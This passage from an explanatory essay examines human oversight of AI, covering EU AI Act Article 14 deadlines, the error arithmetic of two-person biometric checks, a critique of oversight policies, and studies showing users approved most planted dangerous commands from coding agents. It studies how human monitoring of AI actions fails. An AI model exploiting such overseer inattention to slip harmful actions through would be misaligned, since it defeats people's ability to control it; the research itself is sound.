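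These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, the duties take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028, according to an annotated online edition of *Article 14*.

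Awareness is a weak safeguard, since planted errors misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had trained to check a language model's output. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often an overseer catches a mistake, although the off-switch calculation depends on that rate.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm 4%. If they always give the same answer on half of the false matches and err independently on the rest, both will wrongly confirm 12%.

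In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green made a broader criticism based on a survey of 41 such policies. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit the plan to public review. The hotline workers in Allegheny County are a partial exception to his first point, but the original records and their experience helped them catch wrong scores, and a policy that only requires a human in the process guarantees neither.

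### How people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents, which write code and run commands on a user's computer, provide some of the most direct evidence on overseers. Many ask the user for permission first. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, described the result as "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect overseer might approve even more.

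Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with that check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the catch rate is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

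We can apply the formula for unequal stakes to these figures. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the safe ones. With $c=0.136$, asking is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous command is more than about 220 times the benefit of a safe one. With $c=0.05$, the ratio is about 600. The harm from leaking a company's source code might well exceed either ratio, but the harm from deleting a scratch file wouldn't. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

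Users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its commands, 39% of the time. Whether to approve a plan depends on what the user wants, which the user knows best, as the person does in the off-switch game. Whether to approve a single command more often depends on a technical question that the agent may be better placed to answer. Plans also arrive less often. The comparison suggests that designers should ask overseers fewer questions and choose ones that depend on what the overseer knows. It doesn't show that users judge plans well, since many rejections may be changes of mind. Designers could test whether people catch flaws by planting a few flawed plans among the real ones, as Anthropic did with commands.
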